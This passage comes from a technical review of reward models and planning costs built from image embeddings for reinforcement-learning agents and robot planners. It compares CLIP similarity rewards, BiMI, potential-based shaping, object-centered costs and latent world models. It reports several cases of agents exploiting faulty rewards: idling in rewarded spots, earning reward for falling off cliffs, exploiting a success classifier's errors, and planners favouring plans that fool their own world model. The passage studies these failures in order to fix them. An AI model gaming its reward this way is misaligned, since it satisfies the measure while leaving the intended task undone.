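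One of the two reward models scores only the current frame, so it cannot detect the order of events. The other compares a stretch of play with the instruction, but it failed too. Using several frames is therefore not enough if the resulting embedding hardly depends on their order.

### Similarity against curiosity

Huang and colleagues next trained agents on these rewards. Once an agent had received a total reward of 2.0 for an instruction, the program moved on to the next one in the walkthrough. An agent that received 0.5 per step just for standing in a suitable place would advance after four steps without carrying out the instruction.

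The comparison agents trained with DEIR, which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no instructions. All agents also received the game's own sparse reward. The scores combine the success rates on all subtasks, and higher is better.

| Added to the game's reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
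| Similarity of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents did worse with the similarity rewards than with no added reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge is tiny. A map of the rewards in that game shows that agents earned them across large areas, including for falling off cliffs.

The causes probably differ between the games. In Minigrid, the similarity reward also missed many real successes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the game's abstract shapes. The simulator's unfamiliar look is a plausible cause, even after fine-tuning. In Crafter, the fixed walkthrough was itself a handicap because it gave no instructions for a zombie attack, so even a perfect reward for following it might have lowered the score.

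In Crafter, agents also did badly when trained on a reward model that had seemed accurate in testing. Huang and colleagues report that 98% of the pairs that passed the threshold on held-out recordings were correct, and they attribute the agents' poor results to the unfamiliar situations that agents reach during training. But the other accuracy figures in the same table imply that only about 62% to 76% of those pairs were correct, so the reward model may have been less accurate than reported even on the recordings.

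### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A false negative is a success that earns no reward. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm because they reward the agent for going to the wrong place, whereas a false negative leaves it no worse off than it would be without guidance.

Their proof treats the similarity reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. Let V\*(s) be the true value under the best policy. A false positive then means that h(s) is larger than V\*(s). In a framework by Cheng and colleagues, part of the shortfall in performance comes from errors in h, and this part has the upper bound

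bias ≤ (1 − β)γ (B₁ + B₂)

where γ discounts later rewards and β sets how little the agent relies on h. B₁ measures how much h underrates the states that the best policy visits. B₂ measures how much h overrates the states that the current policy visits, compared with their value once the heuristic is part of the reward. The framework calls h pessimistic if it satisfies

h(s) ≤ maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)]

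in every state, where s′ is the next state. In words, no state may look better than its best action can justify. If this holds, B₂ is at most zero and only B₁ remains. A single overrated state can break the condition, and B₂ is then hard to limit. The agent moves toward overrated states, visits them more often and may find more of them nearby.

The argument depends on the assumption that completing an instruction always means reaching certain recognizable states. Without it, one cannot convert a score for a whole recording into a value for a single state. Huang and colleagues concede that some readers may find this assumption strong.

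The argument also has a gap, because a false negative can break the condition too. Suppose the only route to the goal leads from A through B, the reward at the goal is 1, and γ is 0.9. The correct values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If h is right about A but wrongly gives B a 0, then the value computed from the best action at A is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is less than h(A) = 0.9. The condition fails even though h overrates neither state. The proof therefore favors scores that are low in a consistent way, not false negatives in general. It also compares upper bounds, and a higher bound does not necessarily mean worse performance.

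Huang and colleagues tested this more directly in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. They replaced CLIP with rewards computed from the player's position, which rules out the encoder and the game's graphics as causes. Agents with a novelty bonus called RND always learned to reach the exit, with or without correct rewards for each instruction. When agents received small rewards near the right places as well as the correct ones, 73.3% succeeded. When they received rewards for following the instructions in any order, only 16.7% did. Those agents kept walking left to the door for the last instruction's reward without first fetching the key that opens it.

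These agents would still have earned the most reward by completing every instruction, but an easy reward near the start kept them from learning to do so. Even with a perfect encoder, they would have the same problem if the reward ignored order.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as the case in which every instruction reward is a false negative. That agent always succeeded, but agents in the same experiment with neither the bonus nor instruction rewards always failed. Correct instruction rewards were enough for agents without the bonus to succeed every time. Missing rewards therefore do little harm only if the agent has another way to find the goal.

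Another test varied the share of errors. One version removed x% of the rewarded places, and the other added small one-time rewards covering x% of the whole map. The added rewards did more harm. But rewarded places make up only a small part of a map, so the same percentage meant far more errors in the second version. False positives seem to be the greater danger for an agent that explores well, but these experiments don't establish how much greater.

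### A reward that pays once

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues designed BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It pays at most once per instruction:

reward = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

The bracket is 1 if the similarity p(l | τ) between the instruction l and the recent play τ reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The term p(l) is the share of steps at which the previous version of the policy reached this threshold. An instruction that seemed fulfilled at 30% of all steps gives a reward of 0.7, and one that seemed fulfilled at 2% gives 0.98. Giving the reward only once removes the incentive to collect it by standing still, and subtracting p(l) lowers the reward for suspiciously common matches.

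They set q so that about 90% of correct pairs pass. This limits how many successes the reward misses, at least if the agent's play resembles the recordings used to set q. Failures can still pass, and how many do depends on how well the encoder separates them from successes.

The table gives the scores for the reward model that uses the current frame. Results with several frames are similar.

| Added to the game's reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
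|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues stress that BiMI improves on plain similarity, and the improvement is large in Minigrid. But combining BiMI with a novelty bonus clearly beats the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid the two do about equally well, so BiMI has removed most of the harm from the similarity reward but didn't help much beyond that. In Crafter the combination is still far worse than the bonus alone. The player has to eat and drink repeatedly in Crafter, and BiMI gives less reward for instructions that are fulfilled often.

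### Similarity rewards since 2025

Researchers still use CLIP similarity as a reward, though often with corrections. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes it as the technical foundation for rewards from vision-language models. *Preference VLM* (2025) finds that it is often too coarse for tasks such as handling objects, and uses human feedback to fine-tune the model.

The most thorough repair comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*. They found that CLIP's embeddings of five Meta-World tasks cluster by camera angle rather than by task. Along a successful attempt to press a button, the similarity to the instruction swings up and down and sometimes drops as the arm gets closer. They respond with three changes:

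- They fine-tune CLIP on 500 images taken from several angles, so that one part of the embedding represents the scene and a separate part the viewpoint.
- They split the task into stages, each with its own sentence and target image, and shrink the parts of the embedding that do not lie along the direction from the stage's start to its goal.
- They record scores during the first 10,000 steps and push rewards below a chosen quantile toward zero.

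On eight tasks, agents trained with both this reward and a success reward did better than agents trained with Fu and colleagues' method, and about as well as agents trained with a hand-written reward based on the simulator's state. Performance on the button task collapsed during training when the threshold was removed. Agents trained without the stages or the projection learned more slowly but reached the same final success rate.

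Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning only adapts CLIP to Meta-World's graphics. They moved the method to Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and look, without further fine-tuning. It still worked, while a version with the original CLIP did much worse. Fu and colleagues blame their failures on the difference between the encoder's training images and the simulator. The Panda-Gym result suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on 500 images from one simulator also helped in another. CLIP probably represents the positions of robots and objects too weakly in both simulators.

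### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

When researchers add similarity to a success reward, they can do it in a way that provably does not change which policy is best. The method is called potential-based reward shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give the standard form. A potential Φ(s) rates each state, and a step from s to s′ adds

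F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent is thus paid for changes in the potential, not for its level. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the discounted sum of these payments is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy receives the same total from shaping, however wrong the potential is.

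Suppose the gripper hovers in front of a shut door for 100 steps at a similarity of 0.3. Ignoring discounting, adding similarity to the reward with a weight of 0.05 gives the agent 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5, more than a single success reward of 1. With shaping, if similarity starts at 0.1, the agent receives 0.2 on the way to the door, nothing while it hovers, and −0.3 when the episode ends. The total is −0.1, the same as if it had never moved.

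The guarantee requires a success reward. Without one, all policies would earn the same, and the agent would have no reason to prefer an open door. The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy, so a misleading potential can still slow the search.

Reward-Zero, the method by Zhang and colleagues that subtracts resemblance to the starting image, uses the vocabulary of potentials but does not meet these conditions. Its reward is

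R = r_base + β · σ(Φ) · (1 + max(0, Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁))

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the potential passes a threshold. The term r_base can be a difference of potentials, but the rest is not. It pays at every step for the level of the potential, so an agent can earn it by staying in a high-scoring state. It also adds a bonus when the potential rises without an equal deduction when it falls, which can reward moving back and forth.

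This flaw may have had little effect in practice. The paper suggests a threshold of 0.7, but CLIP similarity for a good match is typically around 0.3, so the bonus would be close to zero in almost every state unless the potential is rescaled. Zhang and colleagues show the most detailed training curves for a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. Agents with the added reward succeeded more often than agents with only the hand-written reward, so there is no sign of reward hacking in that task.

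Müller and Kudenko compared direct rewards with shaping during training, using a small vision-language model instead of CLIP. They asked the model which of two images was closer to the goal and trained a second network to reproduce its preferences. Adding the output of such a network directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks, including pressing a button and turning on a light. When they instead used the output as a potential for shaping, agents learned all five tasks faster than with the success reward alone.

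The model's answers were no better than chance for opening a door and a drawer, yet shaping still helped slightly. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that always preferred the wrong image. Agents still learned to open the door and did better than those without shaping. The guarantee against a worse final policy held, but the result suggests that part of the gain comes from additional exploration rather than correct guidance.

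An older alternative is to stop using similarity before it can determine the final behavior. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that the scores of three vision-language models fluctuated strongly during expert attempts. They therefore used similarity only in a first phase, weighted at 0.1 with novelty at 0.9, and then trained the agents on a reward from the simulator. On simulated robot tasks, these agents learned faster than agents that skipped the first phase, and about as fast as or faster than agents that had first trained on novelty alone.

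### Why the humanoid did better

A single frame shows whether the humanoid is kneeling, regardless of how it got there. Most movements toward the pose also change much of the image, so the score can rise before the humanoid reaches it.

Closing a window requires contact with the handle, but a gripper just in front of the handle looks nearly the same as one touching it, and from some camera angles the two may be indistinguishable. When a player must fetch a key before walking to a door, a frame of the player at the door barely shows whether the player got the key first. Other tasks depend on a small object. In the peg task that Zhang and colleagues use to test their score, the peg is about 7 pixels wide in the image that CLIP receives. CLIP divides that image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, so the whole peg fits into one.

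The humanoid's failures fit this pattern. Two of the three poses it did not reliably learn, crossed arms and hands on hips, depend on exactly where the hands are.

The humanoid also trained for ten times as long as Fu and colleagues' robot arm, in a scene adjusted to suit CLIP, and it needed the largest encoder to learn to kneel. Encoder size does not fully explain the difference in results, because similarity from the same large encoder still made Luo, He and colleagues' agents worse on Meta-World.

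Fu and colleagues do not report whether the finished door and window tasks would have scored higher than the states where their agents stopped, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is due to blind spots.

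## Planners given a goal picture that match the robot arm and ignore the object

The arm that moved to the open-door pose without opening the door had a written goal. A goal picture makes this mistake easier because it usually shows the robot as well as the object, and the arm fills far more of the image. Roboticists ran into the problem before CLIP existed. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a common failure of planners that compare a predicted image with the goal image pixel by pixel, which match the arm's position and ignore smaller objects.

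Suppose the arm covers 600 pixels of a small image and a block covers 30. If neither overlaps its position in the goal picture, the arm accounts for about 1,200 wrong pixels (600 where it is and 600 where it should be) and the block for 60. Moving only the arm into its pictured pose removes 95% of the error. The arm would then have to leave that pose to push the block, which raises the error again, as in the earlier example with the door.

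### Five photographs of success

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, gave a real robot arm tasks such as placing one object to the left of another. Five photographs of success defined each task. A video model predicted what the camera would see after each candidate plan, and the planner scored the predicted images in one of three ways:

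- by their pixel distance to the closest of the five photographs
- by their distance to the closest photograph in the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and redraw it
- by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the image shows success

In Xie and colleagues' example trajectories, planners using either pixel distance or distance between autoencoder features moved the arm toward its position in the goal picture instead of doing the task. An autoencoder learns by reconstructing images, and representing large things reduces its error most, so its embedding may be biased toward them, as pixel distance is.

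These examples are single trajectories, and others look different. On the project's web page, the UC Berkeley team shows the autoencoder planner moving a notebook to its absolute position in a photograph. On the same task, the pixel planner tries to match the arm's location and succeeds by accident.

The classifier was trained on 122 other arrangement tasks, with roughly 25 images of success and 45 of failure for each. Xie and colleagues placed the arm at random in every image, so its position was unrelated to success. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. For a new task, the classifier adjusted its weights using only the five photographs.

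On 20 arrangement tasks with unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded much more often with the classifier than with either distance. Xie and colleagues attribute about half of the classifier's failures on single tasks to the planner or the video model, and estimate that at least 85% of the tasks would be achievable with a suitable score. Together, these figures imply a success rate of around 70% for the classifier.

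In a video game where the task was to walk to a given object, agents trained with the classifier succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for autoencoder distance and 33.0% for pixel distance. The game has no robot arm, so distances to example pictures evidently fail for other reasons too.

The classifier sometimes produced false positives, so Xie and colleagues gave no reward unless its estimate passed a threshold. In a task where a simulated gripper had to shape a rope, most of the poorly performing agents still earned high rewards by exploiting the classifier's errors.

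### Separating the robot from the rest of the image

A robot's joint sensors measure its pose precisely. With the robot's shape and the camera's position, a program can therefore work out which pixels show the robot. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, used this to split the planning cost into two terms:

C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖

Here r̂ is the robot's predicted pose and r_g its pose at the goal. ô_w and o_w,g are the predicted and goal images without the robot's pixels. The weight λ determines how much the robot's pose matters, and at λ = 0 only the rest of the scene counts.

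Hu and colleagues plotted both costs along a trajectory that brings an object to its goal. The split cost fell as the object got closer, but the ordinary pixel cost did not, because most of the measured difference came from the robot. The plot is again one example, but they also measured success rates. Each row of the table uses the same predictions for both costs, so only the scoring differs.

| Task | Pixel cost | Split cost |
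|---|---|---|
| Pushing in simulation, exact predictions, 1 cm tolerance | 16% | 95% |
| Pushing in simulation, learned predictions, 5 cm tolerance | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Picking and placing in simulation, learned predictions | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Pushing with a real arm, learned predictions | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

In the first row, the simulator computed the outcome of each plan, which rules out prediction errors. The planner also searched the same way under both costs, so the pixel cost must have caused the difference.

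The goal pictures in these tests showed the object in the right place and no robot, so the planner using the pixel cost tended to pull the arm back toward its base or out of view instead of copying a pose. Both behaviors occur because the arm affects the pixel cost more than the object does.

The table may overstate how harmful the pixel cost usually is, because it covers robots the learned models had not seen in training. On the robot used for training, a planner with the pixel cost and an ordinary prediction model succeeded in 86 of 100 pushes, compared with 92 for the full method. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the pixel cost did so much better on that robot. The other robots may have filled more of the image or stood out more against the background.

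The split also has weaknesses. When Hu and colleagues used only the robot term for picking and placing, the planner ignored the block. When the cost leaves out the robot's pixels, a gripper that hides a misplaced block can lower the cost. They did not find this a problem in practice, but adding a second camera raised the success rate on that task from 8 of 20 to 14 of 20.

### Photographing the robot in a plausible pose

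The usual workaround is to photograph the goal with the robot in a pose it could have while completing the task. If the goal is a block pushed to the right, the picture shows the gripper just behind the block. The arm may then push the block into place just by moving to its own pictured position, so success does not show that the score responded to the block. The picture is also specific to one robot, and someone has to pose the robot for every photograph.

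The workaround fails if the arm has to do something else before reaching its final pose. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation*, still used pixel distance to a goal picture but added a second objective, for which a vision-language model finds the object the robot should approach next. They also tested pixel distance alone, with 30 attempts per task on a real robot.

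| Task | Pixel distance alone | Both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a lamp | 60% | 83% |
| Grasping a towel | 27% | 77% |
| Putting a banana in a bowl | 0% | 60% |
| Wiping up water with a towel | 0% | 37% |

When the planner used only pixel distance, the robot moved straight to the goal position and skipped intermediate steps such as picking up the banana. One remedy is to supply a picture for every step, as Hu and colleagues did for picking, lifting and placing. According to *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026), V-JEPA 2 also relies on manually defined subgoals to pick and place objects.

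### The same bias in modern embeddings

Most of the older evidence concerns pixel distance, which is not an embedding, so it does not show that planners using DINOv2 or CLIP features have the same problem. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested this directly. In nine simulated tasks with objects, they placed the arm and the object independently and calculated

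ratio = (distance from moving only the hand by 5 cm) / (distance from leaving only the object off target)

where "off target" means that the object misses its goal by the task's tolerance. A ratio above 1 means that a finished task with the hand 5 cm out of place scores worse than a failed task with the hand exactly right.

Modern encoders reduce the bias but do not remove it. Across the tasks, the ratio ranged from 6.3 to 35 for raw pixels and from roughly 2 to 14 for DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2. CLIP's ratio was 1.0 for sliding a plate and between 1.9 and 16 for the other eight tasks.

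DINOv2's features contain the object's position, which Sakib and colleagues could recover with a linear function to within the tasks' tolerance. But patches showing the robot, which fill about half the image, account for 72% to 79% of the squared distance between the features of the start and goal images.

A planner based on DINOv2 features solved none of the 72 episodes across six object tasks, even though the simulator computed the outcome of every plan. The same planner solved 96% of episodes in a task that only required moving the arm, so the search itself could work.

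Next, Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal picture with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. With the same distance and search, the planner now solved 65 of 72 episodes. It succeeded by copying a nearby arm pose from a recording in which that movement also moved the object, although the distance was no better at measuring the object's progress. This also explains how a well-posed goal photograph can mask a poor distance measure. Because the test required a demonstration of the same episode the planner had to solve, the result shows the best such targets can achieve.

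### Letting the user name what must move

Ebert and colleagues avoided comparing whole images. The user clicks on a pixel of the object, called a designated pixel, and on the place where it should go. The video model predicts how each part of the image will move, which gives a probability distribution over the designated pixel's position d_t at each future step t. The cost is the expected distance to the goal position d_g, added up over the plan:

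c = Σ E‖d_t − d_g‖

The formula does not include the arm's pose, so copying a pose does not lower the cost unless it moves the object. The cost also falls steadily as the object gets closer to the goal, even if the object cannot reach it within the planned steps.

The planner now has to keep track of the object. When the goal was 15 cm away, it succeeded in 83% of trials with or without a separate tracking method. At 30 cm, it succeeded in 20% of trials when it used the video model's own predictions to follow the object, 45% with a standard tracker, and 66% with a network that matched each new image to the starting image and a goal image. That network can still mix up two objects of the same color. Ebert and colleagues did not test plain pixel error on these tasks, so the results do not show how much the designated pixels helped.

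A click also gives less information than a picture. One pixel does not specify which way the object should face, and a single camera cannot fully determine a position in three dimensions.

### Masks and object-centered costs

A more automatic approach uses a mask that marks the object's pixels and compares only the corresponding parts of the embedding. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tested this on 21 simulated kitchen tasks where a robot must place an object within 15 cm of its goal. They rendered every scene with and without the robot and used the simulator's exact predictions. The table shows how many tasks the planner solved. The first four rows use DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2.

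| What the planner compares | Robot hidden | Robot visible |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 8 | 3 |
| Patches weighted by the object's mask in the goal image | 8 | 2 |
| Patches weighted by the masks in both images | 3 | 1 |
| Average feature of the object's patches | 9 | 5 |
| Center of the object's mask, in pixels | 9 | 8 |
| Learned object distance | 15 | 12 |
| True object distance | 15 | 15 |

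Hiding the robot helps, but a planner using the distance between all patches still solves only 8 tasks, so the arm explains only part of the failure. Weighting patches by a mask does not help consistently. One likely reason is that once the object no longer overlaps its goal position, the patches at that position differ equally from the goal picture whether the object is 20 or 50 cm away. The average feature probably describes mostly what the object looks like, which changes little as it moves.

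Liu and Ding's learned distance compares object positions instead. While a robot holds an object, the object moves with the gripper, so the robot's joint angles can be used to calculate how far it has moved. Liu and Ding used almost 10,000 recordings of such movements to train an encoder and a small network to output coordinates for the object, so that the difference between the coordinates for two images matches the measured movement. With the robot hidden, the planner solved as many tasks using the learned distance as it did using the true distance.

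But these recordings came from the same 21 kitchens. In new kitchens with the robot visible, the learned distance solved at most 3 of 10 tasks with unfamiliar objects and 3 of 9 with new kinds of objects. The method also needs an object mask, which the simulator supplied.

Other planners divide the scene into slots, vectors that each ideally represent one object. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) pairs predicted slots with goal slots so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then adds up the distances between them. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports more efficient planning with slots than with features of the whole scene. Slots can keep a large arm from outweighing a small object because it covers more patches, but the arm still counts if the planner's objective includes its slot. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), one encoder puts the arm and its shadow in a separate slot from the cube's, while another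 mixes features of different objects in the same slot.

A user can also specify the object's target pose in numbers, which is similar to designating a pixel. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a network to convert such a pose into a goal embedding for planners that observe the scene as three-dimensional points. In a task with a cube, the target doesn't specify the arm's configuration, so the network has to fill it in. When the network also received the current embedding, planning worked about as well as with a complete goal observation, but without that embedding the success rate fell by up to 10 percentage points.

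## Planners that search in latent world models

Sakib and colleagues tested DINOv2 features using a simulator to compute the outcome of every plan. Planners normally predict outcomes with a latent world model instead, so a plan may fail because of the encoder's scoring or because the model's prediction was wrong.

### Where the embeddings come from

Most of the evidence concerns DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel. All three use the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search for actions whose final predicted embedding is close to the embedding of the goal image.

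DINO-WM predicts DINOv2's patch embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues replaced them with a single vector for the whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, studied the design of such planners and released the JEPA-WM models. The versions for simulated tasks also use DINOv2 but have a different predictor. Their cost includes a small term for the agent's own measured state, such as its position:

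cost = mean squared difference of image features + 0.1 · mean squared difference of state features

LeWorldModel has no pretrained encoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together on recorded images and actions. Accurate prediction cannot be the only training objective, because an encoder that gives every image the same embedding makes prediction trivial. A second term therefore pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in all directions:

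loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted embedding of the next frame, z is the actual one, and SIGReg measures how far a batch of embeddings Z departs from that distribution. LeWorldModel represents a whole image with 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than models that use a large pretrained encoder.

These planners do well when the goal is near. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, compare success rates for goals that a recorded trajectory reached after 25 or 50 steps. The tasks include Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube; Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose; and TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a doorway.

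| Task | DINO-WM, 25 steps | DINO-WM, 50 steps | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 74% | 14% | 96% | 60% |
| Cube | 86% | 46% | 74% | 64% |
| Reacher | 79% | 20% | 86% | 72% |
| TwoRoom | 100% | 94% | 87% | 56% |

The 25-step figures come from earlier papers and the 50-step figures from new runs, so differences in setup may explain part of the drop. Prediction errors are a likely cause of the rest. The predictor uses its own output as input for the next step, and Maes and colleagues warn that its errors accumulate over longer plans. The distance between embeddings may also be a worse guide when the goal is far away.

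### Executing every candidate

Zhang and Li separated these explanations by executing action sequences that a planner had evaluated only in its world model. They used 144 episodes of each of four simulated tasks. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, the agent must go through a door to reach the other room. The other two tasks were Push-T and reach-wall, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm moves its gripper to a point beyond a wall.

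At the start of each episode, they collected four sets of 64 action sequences: the planner's first round of candidates, its last round, recorded sequences that began in similar states, and simple scripted sequences such as a constant push. They executed each one from the same starting state and calculated its true cost:

J = distance from the goal at the end / largest distance that still counts as success

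A candidate succeeds if J is below 1. The regret of the planner's favorite is its J minus the lowest J in the set. A random pick has an average regret equal to the mean J minus the lowest J. Dividing one by the other, each summed over all episodes, gives the normalized regret:

NR = Σ (J_favorite − J_lowest) / Σ (J_mean − J_lowest)

NR is 0 for perfect choices, 1 for random ones, and above 1 for choices worse than random. Suppose three candidates have true costs of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, and the planner picks the second. The mean cost is 2, so NR is (1.5 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67. The planner did better than average but missed the only successful candidate.

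To separate errors in the predictor from errors in the distance, Zhang and Li also scored the images that the candidates actually led to. The table shows the results for the last of five rounds in a small search, with 64 candidates per round.

| Task | World model | Regret with predicted embeddings | Regret with embeddings of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.59 | 0.08 |
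| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Reach-wall | JEPA-WM | 0.94 | 0.83 |

With both world models, the predictor causes almost all of the regret on PointMaze, while the distance itself causes most of it on Push-T. The predictor and the distance both contribute on Wall.

The distance does worst on reach-wall. Zhang and Li also scored the real images against the goal image from a different episode. With the wrong goal, the choice was no better than random on the first three tasks, so the distance does depend on the goal on those tasks. On reach-wall, the regret was 0.91 with the wrong goal and 0.83 with the right one, so the goal hardly affected the choice. Even with real images, the recorded reach-wall sequence that the planner ranked first was worse than a random pick, with a regret of 1.75.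 In 26% of the episodes, at least one recorded sequence succeeded, but the planner never ranked a successful one first.

The last round is a hard test because the same score has already been used to select its candidates over several rounds. They resemble each other, and their remaining differences may be too small for the score to detect. On PointMaze and Push-T, regret was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the first round and about 0.6 in the last.

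The result for Push-T also depends on the candidates. In a separate test with scripted pushes and a different measure of success, the score picked the best of 32 candidates in 2.4% of cases, which is worse than chance. With real images, it did so in 20.7%. The predictor therefore loses information on Push-T, but this has little effect on the choice among the planner's own candidates.

### Succeeding despite poor choices

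A planner that often ranks its candidates wrongly can still succeed. Zhang and Li compared the small search with the full one, which uses 30 rounds of 300 candidates. They also compared planning once with replanning every five steps. The table shows success rates for JEPA-WM. The last three columns describe the final candidates of a single plan.

| Task and search | With replanning | Single plan | At least one candidate succeeds | Favorite succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
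|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90% | 62% | 90% | 56% | 34% |
| PointMaze, full | 91% | 77% | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Push-T, small | 36% | 13% | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| Push-T, full | 68% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Wall, small | 55% | 27% | 36% | 30% | 4% |
| Wall, full | 88% | 74% | 84% | 74% | 72% |

With the small search in PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful one in 130 of 144 episodes, but the score ranked a successful one first in only 81. Replanning hides these ranking errors because the agent sees where it has ended up and can correct its course. After the full search, the top-ranked candidate succeeds about as often as a random final candidate. By then, the score has already steered the search toward better plans in the earlier rounds.

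New camera images seem to help less on Push-T. A single plan that used as many candidates as a whole episode of replanning succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning. This fits the regret results, since replanning can correct a wrong prediction but does not improve the distance measure.

### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Zhang and Li found that the full search did better than the small one, but did not check the rounds in between. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round. On 148 problems in Wall with DINO-WM, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model's predicted cost for the plan kept falling.

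The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a success rate that rises and then falls can still end above the result of a very short search. Zhang and Li also used a different DINO-WM checkpoint for Wall, one released with JEPA-WM.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. To find the cause, they compared the predicted cost with the true cost, which they computed by applying the planner's formula to the state the agent actually reached. On Wall, the true cost rose after round 11, so the formula would have shown that these plans were getting worse if it had been given the real outcomes. These failures are mainly prediction errors, not cases where the encoder mistakenly maps a real scene close to the goal.

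A longer search tends to favor candidates whose results the model overestimates. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44% did by round 20, so the planner was then selecting mostly for the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate to measure how often this happens. It is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan solved after at least one round. They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some use MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which also samples action sequences but averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs.

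| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved after some round | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
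| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Tian and colleagues think the first seven need repair and the other six are sound. A low rate means only that the search rarely loses a solution once it has found one. The rate doesn't reflect problems that the planner never solves, so Push-T can have low rates even though its distance ranks candidates badly. In PointMaze, prediction errors led to bad final choices in Zhang and Li's test, but the longer search in Tian and colleagues' test lost no solutions. The two tests again used different checkpoints.

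### Wrong labels and failed detectors

Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates and therefore predicts that an action changes the agent's position half as much as it really does. The planner compensates with actions that are too large, so the agent ends up in the wrong place.

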